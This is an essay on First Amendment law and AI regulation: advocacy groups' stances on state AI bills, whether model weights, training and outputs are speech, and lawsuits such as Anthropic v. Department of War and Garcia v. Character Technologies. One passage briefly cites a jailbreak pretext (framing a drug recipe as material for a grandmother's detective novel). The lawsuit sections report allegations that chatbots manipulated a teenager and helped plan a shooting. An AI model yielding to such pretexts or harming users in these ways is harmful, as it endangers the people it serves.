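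FIRE was more specific a year later about the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act (TRAIGA). According to FIRE (2025), the bill would make developers, distributors and deployers liable for systems that might introduce a risk of "algorithmic discrimination", and require developers to publish regular risk reports. FIRE argued that the reports would raise First Amendment concerns where they covered a model's expressive output or its use as a tool for protected expression. It noted that a federal court had already found a similar reporting duty on social-media companies likely unconstitutional. It also argued that the threat of liability would encourage developers to cripple their models to avoid any recommendation that someone might call discriminatory or merely offensive. FIRE said it had seen broad readings of anti-discrimination law silence people on university campuses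 in the same way.

TRAIGA was a discrimination bill, but both arguments could apply to a frontier safety law. SB 53 also requires risk reports, and a developer that could be liable for helping someone make a weapon might train its model to refuse harmless chemistry questions. But FIRE's own qualification may limit the argument about reports. A report on how a model might influence political debate is arguably about expressive output, but a report on how a company keeps hackers away from its weights is hard to describe that way.

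Most of FIRE's work on AI bills has concerned synthetic media. Its *Wave of state-level AI bills raise First Amendment problems*, published in early 2025, named 21 bills. Fifteen regulated AI-generated content about elections, four required labels or other disclosures on AI-generated material, and two banned deepfakes outright. None was about catastrophic risk. One of the bans, a North Dakota bill that failed, would have made it a misdemeanour to create or share a deepfake of someone without their consent. FIRE compared this to outlawing a realistic painting of a busy park unless everyone in the picture had agreed to it. It also objected to mandatory labels on practical grounds, arguing that dishonest people will leave them off and viewers will then be more likely to believe the unlabelled fakes.

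John Coleman gave Kentucky legislators a broader account of FIRE's position on 12 January 2026. Coleman identified constitutional risk in rules that:

- restrict who may use an AI system, or what protected expression a general-purpose chatbot may provide;
- forbid people to create or distribute protected expression with AI;
- make users prove their identity before using an expressive AI tool;
- require government-prescribed labels, watermarks or warnings.

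He asked the legislature to revise SB 4, a Kentucky law from the previous year, because he thought its disclosure and assessment requirements could burden political expression. His first category could cover a safety rule that barred a chatbot from explaining how to culture a dangerous microbe, but only if the explanation counts as protected expression.

FIRE's preview of the 2026 legislative session, *Another year, another session of AI overregulation* (2026), again dealt with deepfakes, chatbots and age checks, along with broad bills that would make developers liable for what other people do with their tools. It did not discuss laws on frontier models, although SB 53 was already law and New York's governor had just signed the RAISE Act. The omission is only weak evidence that FIRE approves of these laws, since the piece was mainly a preview of new bills. FIRE also criticised laws that lead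 developers to "restrict model capabilities" to avoid legal trouble. Many AI safety laws are meant to make developers restrict a few dangerous capabilities, so FIRE would need further argument to show that its criticism counts against them.

### Enforcing existing law against the wrongdoer

FIRE's usual alternative to new AI laws is to punish wrongdoers under existing ones. In its words, "Fraud is still fraud, whether you use a pen or a keyboard". Suppose a man clones a woman's voice and phones her father, pretending that she has been in an accident and needs money. Prosecutors can charge him with fraud whatever tool he used, so they don't need a law on voice cloning. A duty to label synthetic audio would mostly affect honest users.

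Coleman applied the same reasoning to defamation, consumer-protection and civil-rights law. He argued that these laws are more likely to survive a constitutional challenge because they don't single out a technology, and that regulators can adapt them more easily as people find new uses for AI. If legislators find a gap, FIRE wants a narrow amendment aimed at conduct.

This is a legal argument as well as a policy preference. If prosecuting fraudsters would work, a law that burdens everyone's speech should fail strict scrutiny, because it would not be the least restrictive means of preventing fraud.

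The approach makes good sense for fraud and defamation, because there is usually someone to prosecute or sue, and a court can compensate the victim. It is much less suited to the harms that SB 1047 and SB 53 address. No court can compensate people killed by a biological weapon, and another criminal charge is unlikely to deter someone prepared to release one. Both bills also cover serious harm by models acting without human direction, where there might be no human wrongdoer except perhaps the developer.

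The Senate Judiciary Committee noted in its analysis of SB 1047 that California already makes people responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care. A court could apply that rule to a careless AI developer without any new statute. But FIRE maintains that liability belongs with the perpetrator, not the "informational or communicative tools" they use, and it opposes broad developer liability for a model's possible output. EFF wrote in 2024 that developers cannot control what people do with a model after its release. An enforcement policy that also spared developers from negligence claims would leave little to deter carelessness before a disaster.

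### Positions by measure

Measures aimed at frontier models come first, followed by preemption and then other AI laws.

| Group | Measure and date | Stance | Main ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| EFF | SB 1047, March 2024 | Support if amended | Vague terms, criminal penalties, customer records, government control |
| EFF | SB 1047, October 2024 | Opposed | Speculative harms, confusing rules, self-certification |
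| EFF, FIRE, ACLU, CDT | SB 53, September 2025 | No registered position | None given |
| EFF | Export order on Mythos and Fable, June 2026 | Opposed | Free speech, unclear standards, unequal treatment |
| EFF | Ten-year ban on state AI laws, May 2025 | Opposed | States could not respond to new harms |
| FIRE | TRAIGA, early 2025 | Opposed | Compelled risk reports, pressure to restrict outputs |
| FIRE | Bills on labels, deepfakes and elections, early 2025 | Opposed | Compelled speech, limits on protected expression |
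| FIRE | Kentucky's SB 4, January 2026 | Revise | Compelled speech, burdens on political expression |
| FIRE | Chatbot warnings, age checks and limits on emotional support, 2026 | Opposed | Access to information, anonymity, control of content |

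## Are training a model and publishing its weights forms of speech?

EFF applied "code is speech" to frontier models in June 2026 but did not explain which part of a model corresponds to the code that Bernstein wrote. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) treat computing power, data, source code and weights as separate components that a company can open to outsiders to different degrees.

The disagreement is about a model's weights and the training that produces them. The training program and research papers about the model are easier to classify. Engineers write the program in ordinary programming languages for other engineers to read, so it has as good a claim to protection as Bernstein's code, and a research paper has an even better one. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota who denies that weights are generally speech, does not dispute either claim. Mark and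 Scher also expect courts to protect a model's algorithms but not its weights.

### The case for protecting weights

In March 2024 the digital-rights group CDT argued in detail for free-speech protection. The US Commerce Department was then studying open-weight models under an executive order from President Biden, and there were reports that it might restrict their export. CDT, Mozilla and others warned in a joint letter that such controls might "unconstitutionally hinder scientific dialogue".

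In its comment to the department, CDT (2024) conceded that weights are not code. It compared them to a very complex database that only machines can read, which records the strength of the connections between billions of tokens (the words and parts of words that a language model works with). CDT admitted that this might matter, because judges in the encryption cases had relied on some people's ability to read source code. But it argued that weights may still be more expressive than encryption software, because they reflect the characteristics of a vast amount of human writing and imagery. Anyone who runs them can get stories, explanations or pictures, whereas Bernstein's program only scrambled messages. CDT added that people have a right to receive information, so the First Amendment may apply even if neither the developer nor the model counts as the speaker.

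*Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment* (Paradis, 2024) goes further by distinguishing instructions from data. An algorithm instructs a computer, and courts have applied intermediate scrutiny in letting governments restrict instructions for evading taxes or making illegal drugs. Paradis, a lawyer who also teaches at Columbia, argues that a language model's weights are the data that algorithms work on, and that they encode an enormous body of speech, which makes them more like an anthology than a program. He limits the claim to language models. A protein-folding model would get only whatever protection scientific data get.

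In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about how social-media companies moderate posts, the Supreme Court wrote that expressive activity includes "presenting a curated compilation of speech originally created by others". Paradis applies this to training data. He argues that engineers make subtle judgments about what to include so that the model represents the world the way they want, and he objects that journalists often describe training as a robot eating the internet. A model trained only on Fox News transcripts would give very different answers from one trained on MSNBC's.

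Developers also decide a model's character. Anthropic trains its Claude models on a document it calls a constitution, which sets out how Claude should act and why. Özden (2026), in *The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn't Make*, observes that Claude refuses to explain how to make illegal drugs both on the website and through Anthropic's API. It has also become harder to talk Claude out of refusing by, for example, pretending that the recipe is for a grandmother's detective novel. Barthold relies on *Moody* to argue that developers have editorial control over such choices. McMullan and Frazier (2026), in *Who Writes the AI Constitution?*, warn that a law regulating the contents of such documents would run into the First Amendment.

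The case is most convincing for a model's constitution, which people write in English and use to take positions on contested moral questions. A state that prescribed its contents would be prescribing opinions. But protection for the document does not automatically extend to the weights, just as the state can stop someone from building a house that would fall down even though the architect's drawings are expression.

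The remaining argument is that publishing weights shares knowledge. Researchers who have a model's weights can study its internals, alter it and check its developer's claims, whereas API customers see only its answers. When a university laboratory posts a small model's weights with a paper so that others can test the results, it is taking part in scientific exchange, even though nobody will read the numbers by eye.

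### The case against

Rozenshtein (2024) wrote *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* in reply to the joint letter from CDT and Mozilla. He thinks "code is speech" misdescribes *Bernstein*, which he reads as showing only that code can be speech. In his view, a court must still ask whether people use the particular code to communicate ideas, and whether that use outweighs the code's function. He considers weights an easy case because people use them mainly to make a machine do something.

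To illustrate the point, he printed the source code of a toy model next to some of its weights. Anyone who knows a little Python can follow the code, but even a skilled engineer could make no sense of the weights, which are a list of numbers. A real model has billions of weights.

Rozenshtein also answers the argument about sharing knowledge, using an example that Orin Kerr devised to criticise *Junger*. Suppose someone has designed a new padlock and wants to explain how it works. A written description would help, but the listener would learn much more by taking the lock apart. If this made the padlock speech, every object would be speech, because every object is a good source of information about itself. Similarly, a researcher who studies published weights mostly learns about the model.

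Rozenshtein concedes that raw seismograph readings are just as hard to read as weights, and that the First Amendment may still protect them as scientific data. He answers that people use those readings to describe the earth, whereas they use weights mainly to generate outputs. This is also a reasonable reply to Paradis. A court is likely to care more about what people do with weights than about whether computer scientists classify them as data rather than instructions.

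Peter Salib, Doni Bloomfield and Rozenshtein extended the argument to California's SB 1047 in *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, published in Lawfare in 2024 while the bill was before the legislature. They disagreed about whether the bill was good but agreed that the free-speech case against it was weak. They argued that a model's weights fail the Spence test because no human writes them or can read them, so nobody designs them to convey a particular message and nobody who looked at them would understand one.

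Failing the Spence test does not rule out protection, because the Supreme Court has since protected expression without a narrow message. Paradis points out that the First Amendment protects a song's music as fully as its words, although a melody has no literal meaning. But people listen to music, and Salib and his co-authors make a stronger argument when they say that hardly anyone looks at weights to take in what someone else wanted to express.

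Their other main argument is that a safety law such as SB 1047 restricts weights because of what they do. Salib and his co-authors compared this to a ban on outdoor fires during a dry year, which is lawful even though it also stops protesters from burning effigies. They thought a court would apply intermediate scrutiny at most, and that preventing mass-casualty attacks is clearly an important enough interest to satisfy it. But they said regulators could not lawfully reject safety certificates without reading them or deliberately set standards that no developer could meet, and that a law forbidding AI systems to criticise the government would be unconstitutional.

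The argument from function works better for some dangers than for others. The program in *Corley* performed a task, decrypting DVDs. An AI model that breaks into a hospital's computers also performs a task, so a law aimed at that ability looks much like the ban that *Corley* upheld. But a model may help someone make a biological weapon only by explaining how to do it. A challenger could then say that the "function" the state objects to is communication, and the argument would depend on whether a model's outputs are speech.

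Rozenshtein allows two exceptions. If someone published weights to protest AI regulation, the act would express a message and the government would have to satisfy intermediate scrutiny. And a ban on distributing weights might violate users' rights if it stopped them from using models at all, just as a state can't ban a video game merely because nobody reads its object code. He thinks the second exception would seldom matter, since most people use models that run on a company's servers.

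### Does it matter that nobody can read weights?

Something can't be excluded from the First Amendment just because people can't read it in its raw form. Paradis notes that almost all electronic speech is unreadable until a machine decodes it, whether it travels as pulses in a fibre-optic cable or is stored as marks on a CD. The judges in *Corley* said that a novel written entirely in ones and zeros would be no different for constitutional purposes from one in English.

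Still, someone wrote the novel before turning it into digits, and anyone who decodes it gets the same novel back. A model's output depends on the user's prompt, and two prompts may produce contradictory answers. Paradis accepts that language models abstract from their sources far more than ordinary compression does, but doesn't see why this should matter under existing doctrine. One possible reason is that nobody has chosen most of what a model will produce, whereas a musician chose what to record on the CD.

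Compiled code is a closer comparison than a CD, because it too consists of numbers that one machine produces for another. Rozenshtein writes that courts have wisely avoided repeating Judge Patel's view that object code is protected. That claim is hard to reconcile with *Corley*, which CDT cites as support for the view that object code can be expressive. The Second Circuit presumed there that code one programmer sends to another is protected, whether it is source code or object code. By the same reasoning, a researcher who sends weights to a colleague might have a respectable claim in that circuit. But weights are a step further from a human author, because compiling translates a text that somebody wrote line by line and training does not.

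The illegibility argument also depends on the state of interpretability research, which tries to work out what the numbers inside a model do. In 2024 Salib and his co-authors wrote that leading experts had needed months and a lot of computing power "to even begin unpacking" a medium-sized model. That difficulty reflects the available tools, which may improve. If specialists could routinely identify the concepts inside a model, they could testify about what they learn from published weights, much as cryptographers testified for Bernstein.

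Such testimony would help a laboratory that published weights for other researchers to study, but it would do much less for a company whose model a million people download to run. Judge Krause's test in the gun-file case depends on how people use the code and who is communicating with whom, and most people who download a model would want it to do work for them. Kerr's padlock would also remain a problem unless researchers began to learn new things about the world from the weights, and not only about the model. Whether people can read weights is therefore useful evidence about why they publish them, but it shouldn't decide the question by itself.

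### Training is a separate question

A company can train a model without ever publishing its weights, so arguments about sharing knowledge don't show that training is speech. The argument from editorial judgment fits training better, because developers choose the data and objectives at that stage. But *Moody* is an imperfect precedent, because a social-media company shows users the posts it selects, while chatbot users never see the training data as a collection.

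Training could still count as speech even though it happens in private. A law against drafting a novel would violate the First Amendment even if no reader had seen a page. Much depends on which part of the process a law regulates. A state that forbade developers to train on articles criticising the governor would be regulating content, and it is hard to imagine a judge upholding that rule. But a rule requiring locks and alarms at a data centre has nothing to do with expression.

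A limit on computing power is harder to classify. If a state prohibited any training run above a certain number of operations, the limit would apply whether the model was trained on poetry or weather records. In practice, it would resemble a limit on how much electricity a factory may use. Proposals to license training often rely on such industrial comparisons. Mark and Scher, for instance, draw on the rules for aircraft, medicines and nuclear reactors, whose builders need one permit for construction and another for operation.

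Paradis disagrees, arguing that limits on the size of language models should face strict scrutiny, as should limits on the resolution of a picture or the tone of a piece of music. But his comparison seems to support intermediate scrutiny, which normally applies to content-neutral rules, because a limit on resolution applies whatever the picture shows. Even if a court held that training is expression, a general limit on computing power would probably not face strict scrutiny.

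A developer's best precedent may be *Minneapolis Star v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983), in which the Supreme Court struck down a special tax on paper and ink that fell mainly on a few large newspapers. Paper and ink are industrial supplies, but the state had singled out the press. A limit on all large computations would be easy to distinguish from that tax, but a limit on language models alone would be much more vulnerable, especially if its sponsors had complained about the models' output.

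A limit on training compute could also be challenged as a poor fit for the danger it targets. CDT objected that the number of operations used in training does not clearly correspond to any specific risk, which is a serious complaint under intermediate scrutiny. Legislators could improve the fit by also testing whether a model has particular dangerous abilities. But that would probably make the law harder to defend as content-neutral, because the more closely a law examines what a model can tell people, the easier it is to describe as a regulation of content.

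### Anthropic v. Department of War

In 2026 a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon brought some of these arguments before a federal judge. Contract negotiations had broken down over the company's restrictions on using Claude for mass surveillance of US citizens and for autonomous weapons. According to S&P Global, the Pentagon wanted access for "all lawful uses" and said it could not let a private company dictate how to use tools in a national-security emergency.

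On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology (Reason, *Judge Rejects 'Orwellian Notion' That Anthropic Is a Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a directive cutting the company off from military-related business, and in early March his department, which now calls itself the Department of War, designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk". Anthropic sued over all three measures, which Internet Cases' *Court blocks federal crackdown on Anthropic* lists.

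Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in San Francisco granted a preliminary injunction on 26 March. She wrote that the government usually reserves the label for foreign intelligence agencies and terrorists, and that a department worried about its chain of command "could just stop using Claude", according to Michigan Public's *Judge temporarily blocks Trump administration's Anthropic ban* (2026). Breaking Defense (2026) quotes her conclusion that the record "strongly suggests" the stated reasons were a pretext for "unlawful retaliation". She found that Anthropic would probably succeed on three grounds, which Chambers summarises as retaliation against protected speech, denial of due process, and breach of the statutes governing such designations. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool* (2026) reported that she delayed the order for seven days so that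 the government could appeal.

A retaliation claim depends on the government's motive. The government may choose its suppliers, but it may not punish one for criticising it. For Lin, the relevant speech was Anthropic's public statements about the contract dispute. A court doesn't need to decide whether a company's product is speech to hear such a claim, so a bootmaker could bring one if the Pentagon blacklisted it for criticising military policy.

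FIRE and EFF asked for more than that in March, when they filed FIRE et al.'s *Brief of Amici Curiae the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression* (2026) with the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank; Chamber of Progress, a technology-industry group; and the First Amendment Lawyers Association. The brief asserts that "Claude is fundamentally expressive" (quoted in Reason, 2026). The Cato Institute says the brief explains why Anthropic's design choices are protected expression. EFF (2026) argued that developing and running a language model involves many expressive choices, so a government that makes a company remove its guardrails is compelling speech, because it forces the company to express something different.

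The ACLU and CDT took a more cautious approach in Anthropic's parallel challenge to the designation in the federal appeals court in Washington. The ACLU says their brief is about punishment for the company's advocacy on AI guardrails.

If a court accepted the broader argument, the consequences would extend beyond the Pentagon to AI safety laws. A law that forces a company to add a guardrail changes what its model says, just as an order to remove one does. A state that required frontier models to refuse certain requests would face a compelled-speech objection, and the developer could cite the brief that EFF and FIRE wrote for Anthropic. The retaliation ruling does not create this problem, because a legislature can impose the same safeguards on every developer without punishing any of them for their opinions.

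A preliminary injunction is also only a prediction about who will win. Both sides later asked Lin for summary judgment (a final decision without a trial), and FIRE, EFF and their allies filed a second brief on 17 June. Roger Parloff, who covered the hearing live, wrote that Anthropic was seeking a permanent injunction and that Lin had sent the lawyers five questions in advance.

Some supporters of protection recognise that they need a different case. In June 2026 the policy analyst Dean Ball, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Once And Future Fable #5*, asked what facts would best show that creating, distributing and using frontier AI is protected expression, and who outside the labs could sue. Ball wanted to get beyond "'code is speech' copium". A university researcher whom the state had forbidden to publish a model would probably be a better plaintiff than a large company defending a contract,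 because a judge would have to consider what publishing the model communicates.

### Writing a licensing law before the courts decide

Legislators may not be able to wait for that case. In its 2024 comment, CDT advised officials on the assumption that courts will find weights expressive. It ranked the options by how serious a constitutional question each would raise. Requiring a licence before publication ranked as most serious, followed by transparency requirements and then duties to assess and manage risks. CDT had the fewest concerns about rules for particular uses, such as deciding who gets a job or a loan. It suggested that governments regulate a model's functions rather than its expressive content, act after publication where they can, and write laws so that the rest survives if a court strikes down one part.

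In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any system for licensing them should include First Amendment protections regardless. Writing in October, he also reports that open-weight models are quickly becoming more popular in the United States and elsewhere. This makes Rozenshtein's second exception more important than it was in 2024, because a restriction on weights now affects more people who run them.

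Following Vagle's advice makes practical sense. If weights turn out not to be speech, a state that adopted clear criteria, a deadline for decisions and prompt court review will only have done some extra administrative work. If they are speech, a licensing law without those safeguards could fail for the same reasons as the export rules in *Bernstein*, possibly after the state has relied on it for years. The safeguards would not save every law, though. For example, a state that refused licences to models because of the political views in their output would still lose in court.

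## Are a model's outputs speech, and whose?

A chatbot has no constitutional rights of its own. *The Listener's First Amendment* (Dobson Santiago, 2026) recounts a 1983 case in which a federal appeals court refused to hear a free-speech claim on behalf of Blackie the Talking Cat because a cat is not a person. Software is not a person either, so if the First Amendment protects what a model writes, it must be because some human being has a right at stake. *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (Volokh, Lemley and Henderson, 2023) considers three such rights: the developer's right to speak through the model, the user's right to speak with its help, and the user's right to read what it produces.

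Two hypothetical laws show why it matters which right a court accepts. One would require models to refuse to help anyone build a weapon capable of mass casualties, and the other would require them to be politically neutral. Checking whether a model complied with either law would require reading its answers, so both look content-based.

### The developer's speech

A newspaper's owner hires reporters and sets the house rules, and the articles are the paper's speech even if the owner never reads them. Volokh and colleagues argue that a developer does something similar when it chooses training data and uses human feedback to correct a model's answers. But they have doubts about this argument, because companies do many things that influence what they say, including hiring and firing people, and the First Amendment surely doesn't protect all of them. A model also produces a great deal of text that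 nobody at the company wrote, saw or expected.

Corbin Barthold, a lawyer at the think tank TechFreedom, is more confident. He relies mainly on *Moody v. NetChoice*, which concerned Florida and Texas laws that limited how large social-media platforms could remove or demote posts. The Supreme Court's majority explained that a platform engages in expression when it compiles other people's posts into a feed according to its own standards. A state therefore could not force a platform to carry posts supporting Nazi ideology, for example. Barthold acknowledges that this explanation was not strictly necessary to the ruling. The Court sent both cases back because the lower courts hadn't properly considered everything the laws covered, and it discussed feeds to guide them.

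*Moody* left open what happens when less human judgment is involved. The majority said it was not dealing with feeds whose algorithms respond solely to users' behaviour, without applying any of the platform's own standards. In a separate opinion, Justice Barrett, who joined the majority, asked but did not answer whether a human being has made an expressive choice when a platform's owners tell an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and a language model works out which posts are hateful.

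Barthold would ask only whether the finished product is expressive, so long as a person made some choice along the way. He cites *Hurley* (1995), in which the Supreme Court let the organisers of a Boston parade exclude a gay and lesbian group, and argues that the First Amendment would have protected them equally if they had let everyone march. Similarly, Jackson Pollock didn't know exactly where his paint would land, but his paintings are still accepted as expression. Mwafulirwa, in *A Free Speech Dilemma* (2026), would have courts examine the human role case by case, for example by asking how much of the training data people created and whether prompts shape the results. Current chatbots' outputs still qualify as speech under that approach.

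In *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024), the law professor Peter Salib argues that a general-purpose model's outputs are not its developers' speech. A game designer can build a story into software, he says, but the makers of a general-purpose model want it to be able to say practically anything. Most of its answers will therefore be on subjects its makers know nothing about, and many will express opinions they reject. For example, if a user asks for its favourite number, there are infinitely many possible answers, and its programmers would disagree with nearly all of them. Salib compares developers to parents, who influence how a child talks but are not the authors of what the child says. He thinks the same argument applies when the developer is a company, because he reads the case law as letting a company assert only the speech rights of the people behind it.

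This argument is convincing for most of what a model produces. When a chatbot explains how to descale a kettle, its developer isn't communicating anything to the user. But the argument is weaker for answers the developer has deliberately shaped. Salib wrote in 2024 that it was nearly impossible to make a model reliably express one's own thoughts, but developers now put a lot of effort into giving models a consistent character. Barthold cites Google's image generator, which produced images of Asian Vikings and Black Nazis in early 2024. People blamed Google for the message, and Google changed the system. The episode shows that Google had some control over what its model expressed, though presumably nobody there had intended those images.

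A developer's claim is therefore strongest for outputs it chose, including refusals. Barthold himself counts keeping a model from helping to build illegal weapons as an editorial choice. A company could object that a weapons law turns that choice into a duty, but it would struggle to name a message that the law suppressed, since no frontier developer is trying to tell the public how to make nerve gas. A neutrality law would interfere much more with the developer's speech, because it would override decisions about how a model should discuss abortion or immigration, which are much closer to the decisions that *Moody* protected.

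### The user's speech

People use models to draft letters, fill gaps in essays and do research before writing something themselves. Volokh and colleagues compare this to filming the police. A camera isn't a speaker, but several appeals courts have held that people may record officers in public because the recording lets the person who made it say something later. Volokh and colleagues think a model is likewise a tool for speaking and should get the full protection that the internet gets.

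Salib accepts the comparison for some uses, such as proofreading and brainstorming, but not the level of protection. He argues that a model's answer is no more the user's speech than a librarian's answer would be. The answer may still help someone who wants to speak, as a loudspeaker does, and courts usually apply intermediate scrutiny to rules about loudspeakers.

Salib's main precedent is *City of Renton v. Playtime Theatres* (1986), about a zoning rule that kept adult cinemas out of most of a city. Officials had to know what a cinema showed to apply the rule, but the Supreme Court treated it as content-neutral because the city wanted to prevent crime near the cinemas, not suppress the ideas in the films. Salib would defend a weapons law in the same way, since the state wants to prevent mass death regardless of anyone's views on chemical weapons. He adds that the law must be reasonably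 precise, so it should target material help with making especially dangerous compounds and not restrict general chemistry.

Relying on *Renton* has a serious problem. The crime that worried the city was a side effect of having the cinemas there, whereas a weapon recipe is dangerous because somebody understands it and follows it. In *R.A.V. v. City of St. Paul* (1992), the Court repeated that listeners' reactions to speech are not the kind of side effects it meant in *Renton*. *Chiles*, the talk-therapy case, came after Salib wrote and makes his position even harder to defend, although the speaker there was human.

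Even so, a narrow weapons law would barely limit what most users could say. A novelist writing about a nerve-gas attack doesn't need a synthesis that works. Under a neutrality law, a campaign volunteer who asked for a leaflet attacking the mayor might get a balanced essay on the mayor's record instead. The law would prevent people from using the model for political advocacy, which the First Amendment protects most strongly. The state could not rely on *Renton* either, because its only reason for the law would be the political content of the answers.

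### The listener's right to receive information

Volokh and colleagues consider the reader's interest the best argument for protecting a model's outputs, because it doesn't require a speaker with rights. Aristotle is dead and has no constitutional rights, but a ban on reading his works would plainly violate the rights of his readers.

The leading case is *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965). A federal law let the post office hold back "communist political propaganda" from abroad unless the addressee returned a card asking for it. Corliss Lamont wanted an issue of the *Peking Review* and objected to having to return the card. The Supreme Court ruled for him, relying on his rights as the addressee, even though the material came from a foreign government.

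Barthold also cites *Smith v. California* (1959), in which Los Angeles prosecuted a bookseller for stocking an obscene book. The Court thought that if booksellers were responsible for every page in the shop, they would stock fewer books and the public would have less to read. FIRE's complaint that liability encourages developers to cripple their models follows the same reasoning.

Salib agrees that listeners have rights but argues that they are much weaker when the speaker has none. In *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972), American academics had invited a Belgian Marxist to speak at Stanford, and the government denied him entry under a statute aimed at advocates of world communism. The Court recognised that the academics had an interest in hearing him but upheld the exclusion because the government had a legitimate and genuine reason for it. If outputs are like the Belgian's lecture, such a reason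 should be enough to restrict them too.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that *Mandel* was about immigration and has little to do with listeners in general. Salib responds by citing *Pell v. Procunier* (1974), in which the Court let California officials refuse journalists face-to-face interviews with particular prisoners. But judges give officials unusual latitude in prisons, as they do at borders, so a court could easily decline to extend either case to an adult reading at home.

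*Lamont* is also difficult for Salib to explain. He thinks the case was mainly about making dissidents identify themselves. That was certainly part of the problem with the card, but the Court based its decision on the addressee's First Amendment rights. However, Lamont wanted a political magazine, and a right to receive it doesn't imply an equally strong right to working instructions for a nerve agent. Some instructions may fall into a category of speech that the First Amendment does not protect at all.

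The listener's right is therefore the most serious obstacle to a weapons law. If somebody wants to read a recipe, the right can cover it even if no developer meant to publish it and no user meant to repeat it. If a court applied strict scrutiny, the state would easily show a compelling interest in preventing mass death, but it would also have to show that nothing less restrictive would work. Salib thinks a narrow law might pass this test, but he worries that laws narrow enough to survive would provide far less safety.

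The listener's objection to a neutrality law is much simpler. Volokh and colleagues imagine a state restricting what models can say about abortion, gender identity or climate change, in terms that appear to favour neither side. Readers would lose access to arguments that might have changed their minds, and they could object to that loss however the law was worded.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

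Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in February 2024. He had spent months in intimate conversations with Character.AI chatbots that mostly imitated *Game of Thrones* characters. The defendants argued that the First Amendment barred all her claims. Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida ruled on their motions to dismiss in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* on 21 May 2025.

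The judge first held that the company could assert its users' right to receive information. She compared it to a beer seller the Supreme Court had allowed to challenge a sex-discriminatory drinking law on behalf of young male customers. Other judges need not follow her, but this part of the ruling is useful to developers because a company challenging a weapons law could rely on its users' rights without claiming that the outputs were its own speech.

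The company then had to show that the outputs were speech, and Conway found that it hadn't. It had compared its chatbots to characters in video games and to people on social media, which courts have protected. Conway wanted to know how a chatbot resembled those media, and she found that the company had not explained "why words strung together by an LLM [large language model] are speech". After quoting Justice Barrett's questions in *Moody*, she wrote that she was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech "at this stage".

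At an early motion, before either side had presented evidence, Conway declined to decide whether chatbot output is speech. People sometimes cite her ruling as holding that it is not. Dobson Santiago also identifies a gap in her reasoning. Conway let the company rely on its users' right to receive speech, but then looked for a human speaker behind the words. If the right belongs to the reader, it should be enough that the words meant something to that reader.

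Conway also allowed the product-liability claims to proceed where they concerned the app's design, such as its lack of age checks, rather than the ideas in the conversations. Dobson Santiago supports this distinction but admits it is fragile. If a company designs a chatbot to hold a lonely teenager's attention with manipulative language, the defect is the language itself, unlike a missing blade guard on a lawnmower. A weapons law raises the same difficulty, because the design of a model that gives out recipes is dangerous only in that it produces dangerous text.

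In June 2025 the company had asked Conway for permission to appeal immediately. FIRE's *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) supported the request. According to FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* case page, the brief argued that the First Amendment must protect AI output like expression created with any other tool. FIRE also warned that without an immediate appeal, the ruling might stand for years before a higher court could review it. EFF and CDT filed their own brief, arguing that outputs can reflect the choices of both developers and users. EFF warned that if outputs had no protection, the government could ban chatbots that criticise the administration.

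The parties settled in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling.

### Courts since Garcia

Courts had given no definitive guidance by July 2026, according to Navaroli (2026), in *Does AI Have Speech Rights?* Defamation cases have come closest. Two days before Conway's ruling, a Georgia state judge decided *Walters v. OpenAI*, brought by a radio host whom ChatGPT had falsely described as an embezzler. She ruled for OpenAI, partly because the host could not show "actual malice", which the First Amendment requires public figures to prove when they sue for defamation. Dobson Santiago observes that the judge treated the output as if it were a publisher's speech. But the judge did not decide whose speech it was, or whether the Amendment protects outputs in general.

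In July 2026 Google failed to get a similar suit dismissed, one brought by the conservative activist Robby Starbuck over false statements by its AI (Claims Journal, *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit*, 2026). The ruling let the case continue but did not decide who would win.

Justice Barrett's questions have also influenced cases about social media. Barthold complains that the Ninth Circuit and a North Carolina court, like Conway, have used them as an excuse to jump to conclusions. The Supreme Court has not returned to the questions in a case about a chatbot.

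A pending federal suit is closer to the weapons law. A widow alleges that ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the April 2025 attack at Florida State University that killed her husband. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the suit, saying that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). The widow has replied that the First Amendment does not shield the company (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). A judge could still avoid the constitutional question by deciding that OpenAI owed her husband no duty.

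### Why critics of AI speech rights should reject a neutrality law

Salib's theory gives the state wide latitude to regulate model outputs, but he is wary of using it to control opinions. He writes that even where only listeners have rights, it is especially harmful for a government to distort what they can hear "in service of political orthodoxy". He advises legislators who regulate false outputs to police "factual accuracy, not orthodoxy of opinion".

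He does leave some doubt. *Mandel* upheld a statute aimed at one political doctrine, so a court that read the case broadly might uphold other restrictions on viewpoint. But the government had defended that statute on national-security grounds. A neutrality law would have no comparable purpose, because it would target political slant itself. In *Moody*, the majority said that Texas's wish to correct the balance of opinion on social media could not justify its law even under intermediate scrutiny. So treating a model as a mere tool for speech would probably not save a neutrality law.

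To enforce such a law, an official would have to decide which answers are neutral, although a supporter might say that the law takes no side. If a user asks whether the 2020 election was stolen, for example, a model could say no or present both positions as equally credible. President Trump's July 2025 order on AI in the federal government required "neutral, nonpartisan tools" and gave diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of ideological dogma. Barthold thinks the order might be lawful because it covers only the models that the government uses, but he would expect it to fail if it applied to everyone's models.

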